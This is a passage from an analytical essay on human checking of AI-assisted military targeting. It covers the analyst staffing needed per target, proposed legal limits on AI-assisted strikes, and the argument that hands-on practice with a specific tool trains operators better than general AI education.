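This checking need not slow a campaign as much as critics or supporters of fast targeting might think. The Pentagon reported an average pace of about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. At that pace, spending five minutes on each target would take about 28 hours of work a day, which four analysts could do in eight-hour shifts. If a proper check takes an hour, the same pace would require 43 analysts. That is still a small number for a force with thousands of staff, although trained analysts are scarcer than other staff. A headquarters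 that says it has no time to check may have chosen not to assign enough people.

A limit per analyst does not limit the total, because the headquarters can add analysts. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules on the strikes themselves. For instance, the law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

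Neither kind of limit suits a crew defending against an incoming missile. After the Patriot losses, the useful question is which objects the system may engage without a person deciding. The answer has to depend on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

### Teaching people about AI

General education about AI is popular, but it has the weakest direct evidence of these remedies. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, but in the statistical model of those errors, a person's background in AI did not predict who made them. The curve Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a short introductory course could even do harm, by moving people with no knowledge of AI to the level at which reliance was highest. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that a course would have this effect.

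Practice with the particular tool is a better use of training time than lessons on how neural networks learn. An analyst needs to know, for example, that this version missed half the command posts in towns at night, and needs to have been misled by its output at least once. Lessons may help explain such errors, but they can't replace that experience.

Officers who trust a good tool too little should see its local record, including its successes, and the sources behind each mark it makes. They also need a way to take a mark seriously without accepting it. If an analyst thinks a two-storey building is a clinic but the tool marks it as a command post, the commander does not have to choose between them immediately, and the disagreement is a good reason to send a drone to check.
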